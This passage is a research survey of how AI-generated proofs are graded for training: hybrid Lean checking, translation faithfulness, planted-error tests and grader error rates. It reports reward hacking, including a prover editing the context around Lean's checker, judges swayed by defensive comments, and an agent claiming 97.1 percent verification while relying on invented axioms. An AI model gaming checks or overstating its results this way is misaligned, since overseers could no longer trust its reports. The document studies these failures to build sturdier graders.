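Suppose a proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. A short program that tries values in turn finds that n = 40 gives 1,681, or 41², which refutes the claim however convincing the surrounding text is. But the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a program that stopped at 39 would have missed the error. Computer algebra can compare two formulas, and a proof assistant such as Lean can establish that one statement follows from another. A literature search could confirm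 that a cited theorem exists and show what it assumes.

### How FaithSieve tests a proof

Wang, Wu and colleagues built *FaithSieve*, their grader for first-error localization, around this idea. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the proof into single inferences, under instructions not to correct anything. For each inference it records the available assumptions, the current goal, and what the inference changes. The median olympiad proof yields 14 inferences.
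2. The model gives each inference a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system selects the earliest one above 0.6, together with up to six inferences before it.
3. The system turns each selected inference into an explicit claim. For a case split, the claim may be that the cases cover every possibility.
4. If the claim is pure arithmetic, such as 1² + 2² = 7, the computer algebra program SymPy evaluates it. Otherwise the model writes the claim as a Lean statement and repairs it until it compiles.
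5. A semantic checker, also a language model, compares the Lean statement with the original claim. If they differ too much, the model revises the statement.
6. For a claim that looks right, the system searches for a Lean proof. For a suspicious one, it tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample. The search stops after ten minutes.
7. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the language model weighs all the evidence and decides.

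Each test ends as passed, refuted or inconclusive. A timeout or a failed translation counts as inconclusive, because neither shows that the proof is wrong.

In one example, the conditions on a quadratic lead to 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, and the informal proof concludes that a = 4/3. The system kept the conditions as assumptions and proved in Lean that a is not 4/3. The paper's explanation gives 4/5 as the correct value, but the two equations give 8/5. This error doesn't affect the Lean proof, which shows only that a is not 4/3.

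The semantic checker's score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

faithfulness = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score

The first two scores measure how well the Lean statement preserves the claim's assumptions and conclusion. The overall score averages five ratings, such as whether the implication runs in the right direction and whether the statement is trivial. A statement that keeps three of four assumptions and is otherwise perfect scores √0.75, or about 0.87. Some faults disqualify a statement whatever its total, so a Lean statement of the converse fails even if everything else matches.

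### What the evidence improved

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared the full system with a single reading by the same model on their 350 olympiad proofs and 200 university-level ones. Exact accuracy again requires identifying the first faulty step correctly.

| Model and proofs | Exact, single reading | Exact, FaithSieve | Binary, single reading | Binary, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, olympiad | 72.3% | 81.4% | 88.3% | 93.7% |
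| GPT-5.4, university | 75.0% | 84.5% | 87.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, olympiad | 53.7% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, university | 61.0% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |

With FaithSieve, GPT-5.4's verdicts improved only because it rejected fewer correct proofs. On the olympiad set, false rejects fell from 33 to 14 of the 153 correct proofs, while false accepts stayed at 8 of the 197 flawed ones. On the university set, false rejects fell from 22 to 9, and false accepts rose from 4 to 6. Fewer false rejects would help a prover in training, since more of its correct proofs would earn credit, but FaithSieve did not reduce false accepts, which are the errors a prover exploits.

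The semantic checker was essential. When the researchers disabled or loosened it, GPT-5.4's exact accuracy fell to 70.9 percent, slightly below its accuracy without tools. Qwen3.5-9B also scored 70.9 percent, about the same as when it reviewed the small inferences without Lean or SymPy.

But the checker misses many unfaithful statements. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found 20 unfaithful, 13 of which the checker had accepted. Of those 13, six were trivial or vacuous, five had added or strengthened assumptions, and five had a weakened conclusion, with some having more than one of these faults. A vacuous statement, such as a claim about every even prime greater than 2, has conditions that nothing can satisfy, so it can be proved in Lean whatever its conclusion.

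### A valid Lean proof of a flawed argument

A simpler design would translate the whole proof into Lean and pass it if the result compiles. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example in which this design would pass a false proof. They wrote a proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, but factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factorization.

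If that result were the reward, the prover would get credit for the translator's work. A translator that can prove the theorem on its own would pass every attempt at the problem, good or bad, so the prover would learn nothing.

Such mismatches also occur in major results. OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up came with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found a lemma in the written proof that bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and takes a different route. They do not argue that the written lemma is wrong, and Lean still establishes the main theorem. But the Lean code does not verify the lemma as written, and a proof grader has to mark the written argument.

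FaithSieve reduces this problem by testing single inferences. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c would miss an error at b. Testing the two inferences separately makes it harder for the translator to repair the argument.

### How often current systems translate faithfully

*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) measured translation into Lean on 771 theorems with long proofs, mostly from research papers, for which no Lean version was available online. Each system had four tries per theorem. The last column counts theorems for which at least one try produced a complete Lean proof of the right statement, as judged by two leading language models.

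| System | Lean code compiles | Complete proof of the right statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, single response | 89.4% | 23.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Code | 100% | 72.5% |
| AIProver with Claude Code | 100% | 79.8% |

The best combination produced code that compiled for every theorem, but for about a fifth of them it never produced a complete proof of the right statement. Jana and colleagues did not score whether the Lean proof follows the written argument, because they consider no current check reliable enough. A grader needs the translation to prove the right statement and follow the written argument, so the share of translations it could trust can only be lower.

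Short claims are easier to translate than research theorems. Experts reviewed 135 statements from FaithSieve and judged 115 of them, or 85 percent, to be faithful.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests directly for silent repair. It edits an informal proof, for instance by changing a number, and has a language model label the Lean output as faithful to the edited text, reverted to the original, or unclear. A translator that often reverts such edits would hide a prover's errors. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) tries to prevent this by instructing the translating agent to leave a proof unfinished and flag it rather than weaken the statement until a proof succeeds.

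### A marking scheme that a program can run

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) applies formal checking to students' proofs in undergraduate courses. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one. Language models divide it into small units, translate them into Lean, and turn Lean's response back into ordinary language. The system separates declarations, which introduce an assumption, from assertions, which need a proof. An assertion turns green if Lean verifies it and yellow, with an error message, if verification fails.

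A formally valid proof can still skip the step that a course exercise is meant to teach, so LeanSide's design also takes account of intermediate steps that the instructor requires. These work much like the checkpoints in a marking scheme, except that a program tests the claims at each one. A grader that reads a scheme can give points for a lemma that only looks right, whereas LeanSide has to find a proof of it.

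Two features of LeanSide that suit students would cause problems in training. LeanSide shows students how it has interpreted each step, so they can catch mistranslations. Training would give a prover no incentive to correct a mistranslation that raises its reward. LeanSide also marks every declaration green, because students may introduce assumptions freely. A prover could declare the difficult claim as an assumption and then derive the conclusion from it, so a training grader would have to check that the final result rests only on the problem's assumptions.

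### Exploitation around a formal checker

In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Meituan's LongCat team (2026) trained a model to write formal proofs, using a reward that included whether Lean accepted the proof. Around training step 80, the share of attempts that passed surged. The team found that the model was exploiting the program around Lean. That program checked that the code compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but let the model edit the rest of the file, including the context the theorem depends on.

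The team then wrote a program that parses each Lean file into a tree of its components, compares the tree with the original problem, and rejects forbidden changes. They resumed training from step 80 with the new check in the reward. To compare the two models, they had each one write proofs for 1,024 training problems.

| Checks passed | Exploiting model, step 100 | Model after the repair, step 96 |
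|---|---|---|
| Compiles as a complete proof | 1,003 | 715 |
| Also keeps the target theorem | 999 | 702 |
| Also passes the structure check | 286 | 499 |

Under the old checks, the exploiting model appeared to solve almost every problem, but 71 percent of its accepted proofs failed the structure check. The model trained after the repair had a much lower apparent score but produced far more valid proofs. It still wrote 203 proofs that only the old checks would have accepted, but these no longer earned a reward.

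A hybrid grader for informal proofs avoids this problem if the grading system writes all the Lean code. The prover can then influence the code only through the wording of its proof. But a structure check compares one formal text with another, so it would not detect that the translator had changed the meaning of an informal claim.

### Cost and reach during training

FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, 137 times as many as a single reading. At that rate, grading a batch of 1,024 attempts would take about 128 million tokens instead of 0.9 million, plus the computing time for the Lean searches.

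FaithSieve was more accurate than repeated readings that used about as many tokens. On 200 short reasoning problems about arithmetic, tracking objects and matching brackets, it reached 61.0 percent exact accuracy with Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 51.0 percent for a vote among 241 direct judgements. A system that divided the solutions and debated possible errors without tools reached 55.5 percent with 83 percent of the tokens.

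Most inferences are never formally tested. In the olympiad proofs, the suspicion search selected 1,720 of 5,458 inferences (31.5 percent) as candidates for formal testing. In a human audit, the selected inferences included the first error in 23 of 25 flawed proofs. The search may do worse during training, because the prover would be rewarded for errors that don't look suspicious. The olympiad set also contains only algebra and number theory. Wang, Wu and colleagues expect geometry and combinatorics to be harder, since Lean needs suitable definitions for diagrams and counting arguments.

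*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time Lean adds to training runs, though on problems with final answers. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions, and a Lean pipeline tests only the most common answer. If Lean confirms it, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A training step took about 100 seconds with an answer key. The Lean pipeline added about 200 seconds when every answer was new, whereas a 72-billion-parameter judge added about 80.

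The program needed less computation later in training because it stored its results and the same answers kept recurring. Storing results would help much less with written proofs, since two attempts rarely contain the same text. A proof grader would also have to test each attempt separately, not just one answer for the whole group.

The Lean pipeline rewarded fewer wrong answers than a language-model judge did. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5 percent were correct, compared with 75.9 percent for the judge. But it accepted 88.0 percent of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the stages before the Lean proof, such as translation.

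### Scoring an inconclusive check

The same study compared four rewards for groups in which Lean could not confirm the most common answer. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, with training on an answer key for comparison.

| Reward when the check is inconclusive | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the most common answer anyway | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
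| Reward a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Give every solution zero | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Slightly penalize the most common answer and favour agreement among the rest | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key throughout | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Rewarding an unconfirmed answer seriously damaged both Qwen models, because they learned to agree on unverified answers. Giving the whole group zero reward was much safer, because the model then learns nothing from that group. The fourth rule did best, but it depends on solutions sharing a final answer and has no obvious counterpart for proofs.

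Giving zero reward for an inconclusive check is a worse choice when each proof has its own check. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are correct, but Lean confirms only two and the other two checks time out. The rewards are then 1, 1, 0 and 0, so two correct proofs get an advantage of −0.5. Over time, the prover would learn to avoid arguments that are hard to formalize, even when they are correct. If an inconclusive check counted as a pass, the prover would instead learn to write claims that the translator cannot handle.

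AIProver's own reward gives partial credit: 0.05 for code that does not compile, 0.30 for a complete proof of the wrong statement, and 0.50 for an incomplete proof of the right one. This makes sense for training a translator, which can learn to translate better. Using it to train a model that writes informal proofs would again favour text that is easy to formalize.

It is more neutral to let the ordinary grader's mark stand when a check is inconclusive, much as FaithSieve does, and to lower it when a tool refutes a claim. Raising the mark because a Lean proof succeeded calls for more caution, since the semantic checker accepted many unfaithful statements. Refutations can also be wrong, because a translation that drops an assumption may turn a true claim into a false one. The arithmetic check avoids most of this risk and takes very little compute, but it covers only claims without variables.

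Under this rule, only the ordinary grader guards against errors in claims that the tools cannot test. The training team should track the share of checks that are inconclusive. If that share rises along with the reward, the prover may be moving towards claims that the tools cannot test.

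## How are graders tested with planted errors, and can the failures be trained away?

Whatever checks a grader runs, its builders need to know which errors it misses. Expert marks give only a partial answer, since experts miss errors too. In a planted-error test, the testers know where the error is because they put it there:

1. They take a proof known to be correct.
2. They change one thing so that the argument fails.
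3. They confirm that it does fail.
4. They give the altered proof to the grader and count how often it notices.

The divisor sequence from QED-Nano's training problems shows why the third step matters. Its proof uses the inequality d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1, where d(m) is the number of divisors of m. If a tester changes this to d(m) ≤ m/2, it becomes false, since 4 has three divisors, and the proof fails. But if the tester writes d(m) ≤ m/2 + 2 and adjusts the later constants, the inequality is weaker but still true, and the proof still works. A grader would be right to accept the second version, but a careless tester would count the acceptance as a miss. The theorem is true in both cases, so the grader cannot find the error by checking the conclusion.

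Testers also need some unaltered proofs, because a grader that fails everything would catch every planted error. An independent check should confirm that each planted error is real, as the doubtful labels in the LeanPRM data suggest. The grader should get credit only for identifying the planted error, not for rejecting the proof on other grounds.

### Errors that a program can confirm

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports a test with all of these controls. The proofs use propositional logic in a notation simple enough to explain in a prompt. Each step states a formula and the earlier formulas it follows from. Theorem-proving programs supplied 300 correct proofs, typically about 70 steps long. The researchers corrupted 53 of them, for example by negating the conclusion of a step, and a logic solver confirmed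 that each altered step was invalid. A model got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it named the faulty step.

| Grader | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected with the faulty step named | Right verdicts on all 300 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 88% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 91% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 75% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 64% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 2% | 19% |
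| A grader that passes everything | 0% | 0% | 82% |

GPT-4.1 has a perfect score in the first column only because it rejected almost every proof. The problem is less obvious with GPT-5.2, which rejected nine in ten flawed proofs but named the faulty step in fewer than two thirds of them, and also rejected 12 percent of the correct proofs.

Even the strongest models did poorly on much longer proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou made a set of 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, with many nested assumptions, and planted one error in each of nine. The best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the right verdict on 69 percent. Passing every proof would have scored 82 percent, so the model must have rejected at least six correct proofs.

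A grader that catches an error in one proof may miss it in another. In another task, GPT-5 flagged one proof for skipping a required double-negation step but accepted another with the same error. A thorough test would therefore plant the same error in several proofs.

### How Theoria exposes hidden premises

A proof in ordinary language can also go wrong in what it leaves unstated. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a grader designed to bring such assumptions into view. A language model first rewrites the solution as a series of states. Each state lists what the argument has established so far and what it still has to find. Each move to the next state carries one justification: a cited result, a computation, or a fact given in the problem. The justification has to account for every difference between the two states:

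changes between the states ⊆ changes that the justification allows

(The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right.)

Suppose one state contains ax = ay and the next contains x = y, with a computation as the justification. Cancelling a is valid only if a is not zero, so the grader should reject the step if the earlier state does not include that condition. Someone reading the same argument as prose could easily assume the condition without noticing.

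A separate judge handles each kind of justification. One redoes the calculations, another checks that a cited result exists and applies, and a third compares the facts stated as given with the problem. A further judge checks that the first state assumes nothing extra. A filter can overrule the rejection of a step, but only if every objection is pedantic.

This format cannot expose every error. If the first state replaces "at most" with "at least" and the judge misses the change, all the later steps may still be valid. The meaning of a term can also shift gradually without any single step looking wrong.

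Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that the format would help with hidden premises and invented citations, but not with arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems, which are just as visible in prose. They tested this on 95 machine-generated proofs, each with one planted error, from 15 subjects including physics, biology and economics. Theoria's judges and a single judge of the whole proof both used GPT-5.5 with web search.

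| Planted error | Number | Theoria caught | Whole-proof judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

The whole difference comes from the two predicted classes, mostly from hidden premises. On 13 proofs only one of the methods caught the error, and in 12 of these it was Theoria. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3 percent of the time. (The paper gives 0.17 percent, which counts only splits in Theoria's favour.)

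The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The test included 15 unaltered proofs, but Saldivar and Slivinski do not report how many of them each method rejected. In a smaller test with 24 handmade errors, Theoria caught all 24 and the whole-proof judge caught 22, and neither ended up rejecting any of the six unaltered proofs. But a grader that wrongly rejects a third of correct proofs would still accept all six about 9 percent of the time.

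### Persuasive comments and long wrong proofs

A grader may also accept a flawed proof because it is long or includes a convincing defense of its correctness. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested this on proofs written in Lean rather than ordinary language. The benchmark contains 250 pairs, each with a correct and a wrong proof of the same competition theorem. Claude Opus 4.5 helped make the wrong proofs in five ways, with 50 pairs for each. Checks in Lean confirmed that the wrong proofs fail, except for those containing Python code, which are not valid Lean.

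The table gives the share of pairs on which a model picked the correct proof in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Wrong proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | CompassJudger-14B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof with one small change | 46% | 26% | 28% | 16% |
| Failed proof with comments defending it | 52% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Python code in place of Lean steps | 72% | 38% | 100% | 48% |
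| New proof with a typical model mistake | 50% | 46% | 12% | 20% |
| Long, sophisticated-looking wrong proof | 60% | 36% | 2% | 10% |

CompassJudger, a model trained to compare responses, spotted the Python code every time but almost never chose correctly when the wrong proof was long. Over the whole benchmark, it chose the same proof in both orders on 76 percent of pairs, picking the correct proof on 35 percent of all pairs and the wrong one on 41 percent.

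Training DeepSeek-Prover to write Lean proofs did not teach it to judge them. It mostly picked whichever proof came first, choosing the correct proof 95 percent of the time when that proof was first and 10 percent of the time when it was second.

Each row uses different wrong proofs, so the scores do not show how much the comments or the length contributed. To measure that, testers would have to present the same flawed proof with and without the comments. Nobody needs a language model to reject these proofs, because Lean does so reliably, but using Lean makes the labels certain.

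Shabadi, Naik and colleagues found in *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (2026) that frontier judges still miss planted errors, most often in research-level texts, and that more reasoning helps them catch only some of those they missed.

### Producing flawed proofs for training

A team can train a grader on flawed proofs as well as test it on them. For their ProofVerifier graders, Yang and colleagues gave models several tasks that tend to introduce errors, rather than planting specific ones, and then worked out which of the resulting proofs were flawed.

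| Task | Proofs kept | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a correct proof in the model's own style | 7,219 | 11% |
| Prove the statement from scratch | 5,442 | 49% |
| Fill in key steps removed from a correct proof | 2,310 | 72% |

Filling in missing steps comes closest to planting an error, because most of the proof is still correct and written by a human. In one example, two players write S or O on a row of 2,000 squares, and the first to complete SOS wins. In the reference proof, the second player wins by building a trap of two S's with two empty squares between them. The model's version explains why a trap wins but asserts without proof that the board is large enough for the second player to eventually build one. Proofs written from scratch had cruder faults, such as a nonexistent theorem attributed to a named mathematician.

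The problems came from olympiads and the Putnam competition, and four models wrote proofs for them. The full set of 20,904 proofs also includes human solutions and 1,489 refusals and empty proofs. The refusals and empty proofs serve the same purpose as the contentless answers used to train the Master-RMs.

Nobody knew in advance which proofs were flawed, so Yang and colleagues had three models make five judgements of each proof and kept only the proofs on which all five judgements agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, task and model. The team discarded 12 of the 30 combinations checked because the human checkers agreed with the models too rarely.

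Unanimous verdicts were sometimes wrong. All five judgements were "flawed" for 13 of GPT-5-mini's rewritten USA Mathematical Olympiad proofs, but the human checkers agreed about only four. The checkers also found flaws in six of 19 unanimously accepted Putnam proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the combinations that the team kept, people and models agreed 94.3 percent of the time on average, so about one label in 18 could be wrong. If the wrong labels come from a shared blind spot, the new grader will learn it in training. Keeping only unanimous cases probably also removes many of the hardest proofs. A confirmed planted error avoids both problems because its label does not depend on any grader's opinion.

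### The reward and what the grader learned

During training, the grader writes an analysis followed by a verdict. It earns the reward only if the verdict matches the label and a second model finds no malformed reasoning of the kind seen in the failed runs. In one stretch of training, the second model flagged 0.6 to 2 percent of outputs.

The length of the analysis caused a further problem. Early in training, the grader tended to accept proofs with a brief comment, while a well-founded rejection needed a longer explanation. GRPO's original formula gives each response the same total weight, so every token in a short acceptance gets a stronger push, and the grader drifted towards superficial verdicts. Giving every token the same weight had the opposite effect and led to long, repetitive analyses. Yang and colleagues combined the two rules for a group of G responses:

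weight of a token = 0.6 / (G × length of its response) + 0.4 / (total length of all G responses)

If a group has two responses, of 200 and 1,800 tokens, the short one gets 50 percent of the total weight under the first rule, 10 percent under the second, and 34 percent under the combination.

The test set had 238 human-labelled proofs of 51 problems not used in training. Training raised the eight-billion-parameter grader's accuracy from 71.6 to 76.8 percent and the 32-billion-parameter grader's from 72.5 to 82.4 percent. For the smaller grader, Yang and colleagues also sorted the 97 flawed proofs by type of error.

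| Error in the proof | Share of flawed proofs | Caught before training | Caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Invented result | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

Averaged over the three types, the share of flawed proofs the grader caught rose from about 44 to 57 percent. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that the grader did not become harsher on correct proofs, accepting about 90 percent of them both before and after training. But the trained grader still accepted about 43 percent of flawed proofs, which would give a prover many errors to exploit.

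Variety in the training data mattered a great deal. When Yang and colleagues removed the variety of tasks, accuracy fell to 69.9 percent, below that of the untrained model. Removing it also cut the data to a third, though the number of training steps stayed the same. Reducing the variety of problem sources or of the models that wrote the proofs lowered accuracy less, to 72.9 and 74.1 percent respectively.

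A grader can also learn patterns specific to one dataset. OPC-R1-8B started from the same model as ProofVerifier-8B but was trained on about 3,000 expert-labelled proofs from another collection. It scored 82.0 percent on that collection's test, where ProofVerifier-8B scored 75.7 percent. On the ProofVerifier test it scored 64.6 percent, seven points below the starting model before training.

### When the style changes

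A prover's style changes as it trains, so a grader has to recognize errors even when the wording is unfamiliar. To test this, Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite their test proofs in three other styles while keeping each proof's logical structure.

| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| Textbook | 65.2% | 68.5% |
| Research article | 65.0% | 67.5% |
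| Mathematics forum | 56.7% | 58.2% |

They describe the trained grader as robust because it improved in every style. But it improved less in the new styles, and its accuracy drops by 8 to 19 points when the style changes. On the forum versions it does slightly worse than a grader that passes every proof, which would score 59 percent if the labels still hold. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself, since forum posts leave more steps to the reader and Gemini could have introduced or fixed a gap in a proof. Even so, the result suggests the grader had partly learned to recognize how flawed proofs in its training data were written.

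### Do planted errors resemble a trained prover's errors?

Exposure, as Lyu and colleagues define it, depends on how often the prover makes an error and how often the grader accepts it. A planted-error test measures only the second. A third of the errors in Theoria's test were hidden premises. If nine in ten of a prover's errors were hidden premises, and the detection rate for each kind of error stayed the same, the whole-proof judge would score 66 percent instead of 83, and Theoria 91 instead of 95. Training against the whole-proof judge would push the prover toward hidden premises, because the judge missed them most often.

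The planted classes may also leave out common faults. More than half of the flawed proofs in the ProofVerifier test had incomplete logic, but Theoria's classes do not include missing cases or unfinished arguments. A tester could plant such an error by deleting a case, though the surrounding text might reveal the deletion. A strong model's own mistakes are harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found, because the rest of the argument is consistent with them.

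Theoria's results on ordinary mistakes are a reason not to rely on planted errors alone. Saldivar and Slivinski also ran it on a model's answers to 185 difficult questions with known answers. It certified 105 of the model's answers, of which 96 matched the key. For two judges that rated each answer as a whole, 97 and 98 of the 105 answers they rated highest were correct. So Theoria's clear advantage on planted errors disappeared on errors the model had made by itself. Theoria also did not certify 58 of the model's 155 correct answers. But the key covers only final answers, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one on expert-marked proofs would be.

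Errors that models make naturally can be crude. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took 928 invalid steps from proofs that nine leading models had written. In one step, GPT-5.2 inferred A from "A or B". When they showed each step on its own to the model that had written it, the model recognized it as invalid every time and gave a counterexample. The models made errors in the middle of long proofs that they could identify in isolation. This supports grading steps separately, and it means that even a crude planted error can be realistic if the surrounding argument is long enough.

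Other natural flaws involve more than a single step. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote formal proofs about cryptographic code and reported success on 97.1 percent of the conditions it had to verify. People who audited the whole library found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented. In 10 of these cases, the claimed property was false for some inputs. Five other proofs worked for their own targets but broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The verifier's output for each target showed neither problem. A test that changes one line in one proof would not have prepared a grader for these failures, which appear only when someone checks what the whole collection of proofs assumes.

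Testers could make planted errors more like a prover's own by planting them in the prover's correct proofs and repeating the test at several points during training, so that the errors at least appear in the prover's current style. Testers could also collect the flawed proofs that experts find among those the grader accepted, and plant the same kinds of error in other proofs. If the grader trains on some of these errors, the testers should keep some kinds out of training entirely and use them only for testing, because new examples of a familiar kind would not show whether the grader can detect an unfamiliar one.

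## How strict should the grader be during training?

Even a well-tested grader makes mistakes, but its builders can influence which kind it makes more often. A stricter prompt or a unanimity rule makes the grader accept flawed proofs less often but reject correct ones more often. If the errors are random, a short calculation shows how much each kind harms training, but the calculation can be badly wrong if the prover can learn to trigger the errors.

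### What constant error rates do to the learning signal

Suppose the grader passes every flawed proof with probability a and fails every correct one with probability b, whatever the proof looks like. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, a flawed proof earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b. One formula covers both cases, with c = 1 for a correct proof and c = 0 for a flawed one:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × c

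If a share p of the attempts at a problem is correct, the expected mean reward is a + (1 − a − b) × p. Subtracting this mean gives the expected advantages:

correct proof: (1 − a − b) × (1 − p)

flawed proof: −(1 − a − b) × p

The separate term a cancels out because it is part of every attempt's expected reward. A faultless grader would give advantages of 1 − p and −p, so the errors multiply the learning signal by 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's J. Training favours correct proofs if J is positive, flawed proofs if it is negative, and neither if it is zero. Gupta and Joshi use this result in their survey to explain why provers can tolerate many random errors. By this measure, false accepts and false rejects are equally harmful, because raising either rate by ten percentage points lowers J by 0.1.

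### A lenient and a strict grader

The audit of NVIDIA's panel lets us compare a lenient grader with a strict one. The lenient grader, which uses eight judgements by the general release, accepted 31.6 percent of flawed proofs and rejected 22.8 percent of correct ones, so its J is 0.46. The strict grader, the competition panel with 16 judgements, accepted 1.1 percent of flawed proofs and rejected 81.3 percent of correct ones, so its J is 0.18. Measured by J, the lenient grader's signal is about two and a half times as strong.

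Suppose a prover writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct. The lenient grader accepts 77 correct proofs and 284 flawed ones, so 21 percent of the proofs it rewards are correct. The strict panel accepts 19 correct proofs and 10 flawed ones, so 65 percent are correct, which makes it clearly better by this measure.

If the error rates are constant, J better predicts the direction of training. The lenient grader accepts many flawed proofs because there are so many of them, but it still rejects any given one about two thirds of the time. Over many attempts, training therefore makes flawed proofs less likely and correct ones more likely.

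The effect of J depends on the training formula, however. The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For this formula, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that a correct proof's expected advantage exceeds a flawed one's by J divided by that standard deviation. A grader that rarely accepts proofs makes the standard deviation small, which enlarges the difference. In very large groups with 10 percent correct attempts, the difference is 0.95 for the lenient grader and 1.06 for the strict panel. In groups of 16, it is about 0.92 for the lenient grader and 0.62 for the strict panel, because the strict panel often rejects every proof in a group and the prover then learns nothing from that group.

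Neither pair of error rates would be the same in training. Moshkov and colleagues filled the audit set with difficult, high-scoring proofs, whereas a prover's early attempts contain cruder errors that even a lenient grader may catch. They also built the strict panel for search, where false rejects do less harm than in training.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their theory on Python programming with a three-billion-parameter model, deliberately corrupting the rewards at different rates. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the formula predicts. The theory also predicts that, given enough time, a noisy grader with positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a faultless one. This prediction assumes the model sometimes writes a correct answer, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

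Real training runs end before a model trained with a noisy grader catches up with one trained with an error-free grader. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 without grading errors. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts. False accepts therefore lower the score slightly more than the formula suggests.

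Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used short Python problems, each with three tests. In their main experiment, they took attempts in groups of 16 and, with a fixed probability for each group, reversed all its test results. With up to 20 percent of groups reversed, an eight-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of what it achieved when trained without reversals. At 30 percent it lost about two points, and at 40 percent its best score fell by eight points. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and the uncertainty at 20 percent allows for a loss of nearly three points.

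Reversing the results of a whole group is a mild error because it still separates good attempts from bad ones, even though it sometimes rewards the bad ones. When Plesner and colleagues reversed individual results instead, a 10 percent error rate lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups at the same rate. A proof grader can easily misjudge one attempt but not the others in its group, so its errors may do more harm than the main experiment suggests.

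They also varied false accepts and false rejects separately, in a grid of 25 combinations. The table gives the best score for nine of them.

| False rejects | 5% false accepts | 30% false accepts | 50% false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

In the grid, 50 percent false rejects with 5 percent false accepts scored 0.896 and the opposite combination scored 0.878, but Plesner and colleagues explicitly warn against taking this as evidence for strictness. For each group of attempts, the program decided once whether to turn all passes into fails and, separately, whether to turn all fails into passes. If it did only one, every attempt got the same reward and the prover learned nothing from that group. If it did both, the rewards were reversed. Swapping the two error rates does not change how likely a group's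 rewards are to be preserved, erased or reversed, so the design cannot show which error does more harm. Nearly every combination also had only one training run.

Gupta and Joshi describe an open disagreement over whether to reduce false accepts or maximize J. They cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to reduce false accepts, but the grid does not support that advice.

### Why systematic errors behave differently

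A random grading error is equally likely on any flawed proof, while a systematic error depends on something in the text, such as a phrase, a format or a type of argument. The prover can learn to trigger systematic false accepts, and the grader's false-accept rate then rises during training.

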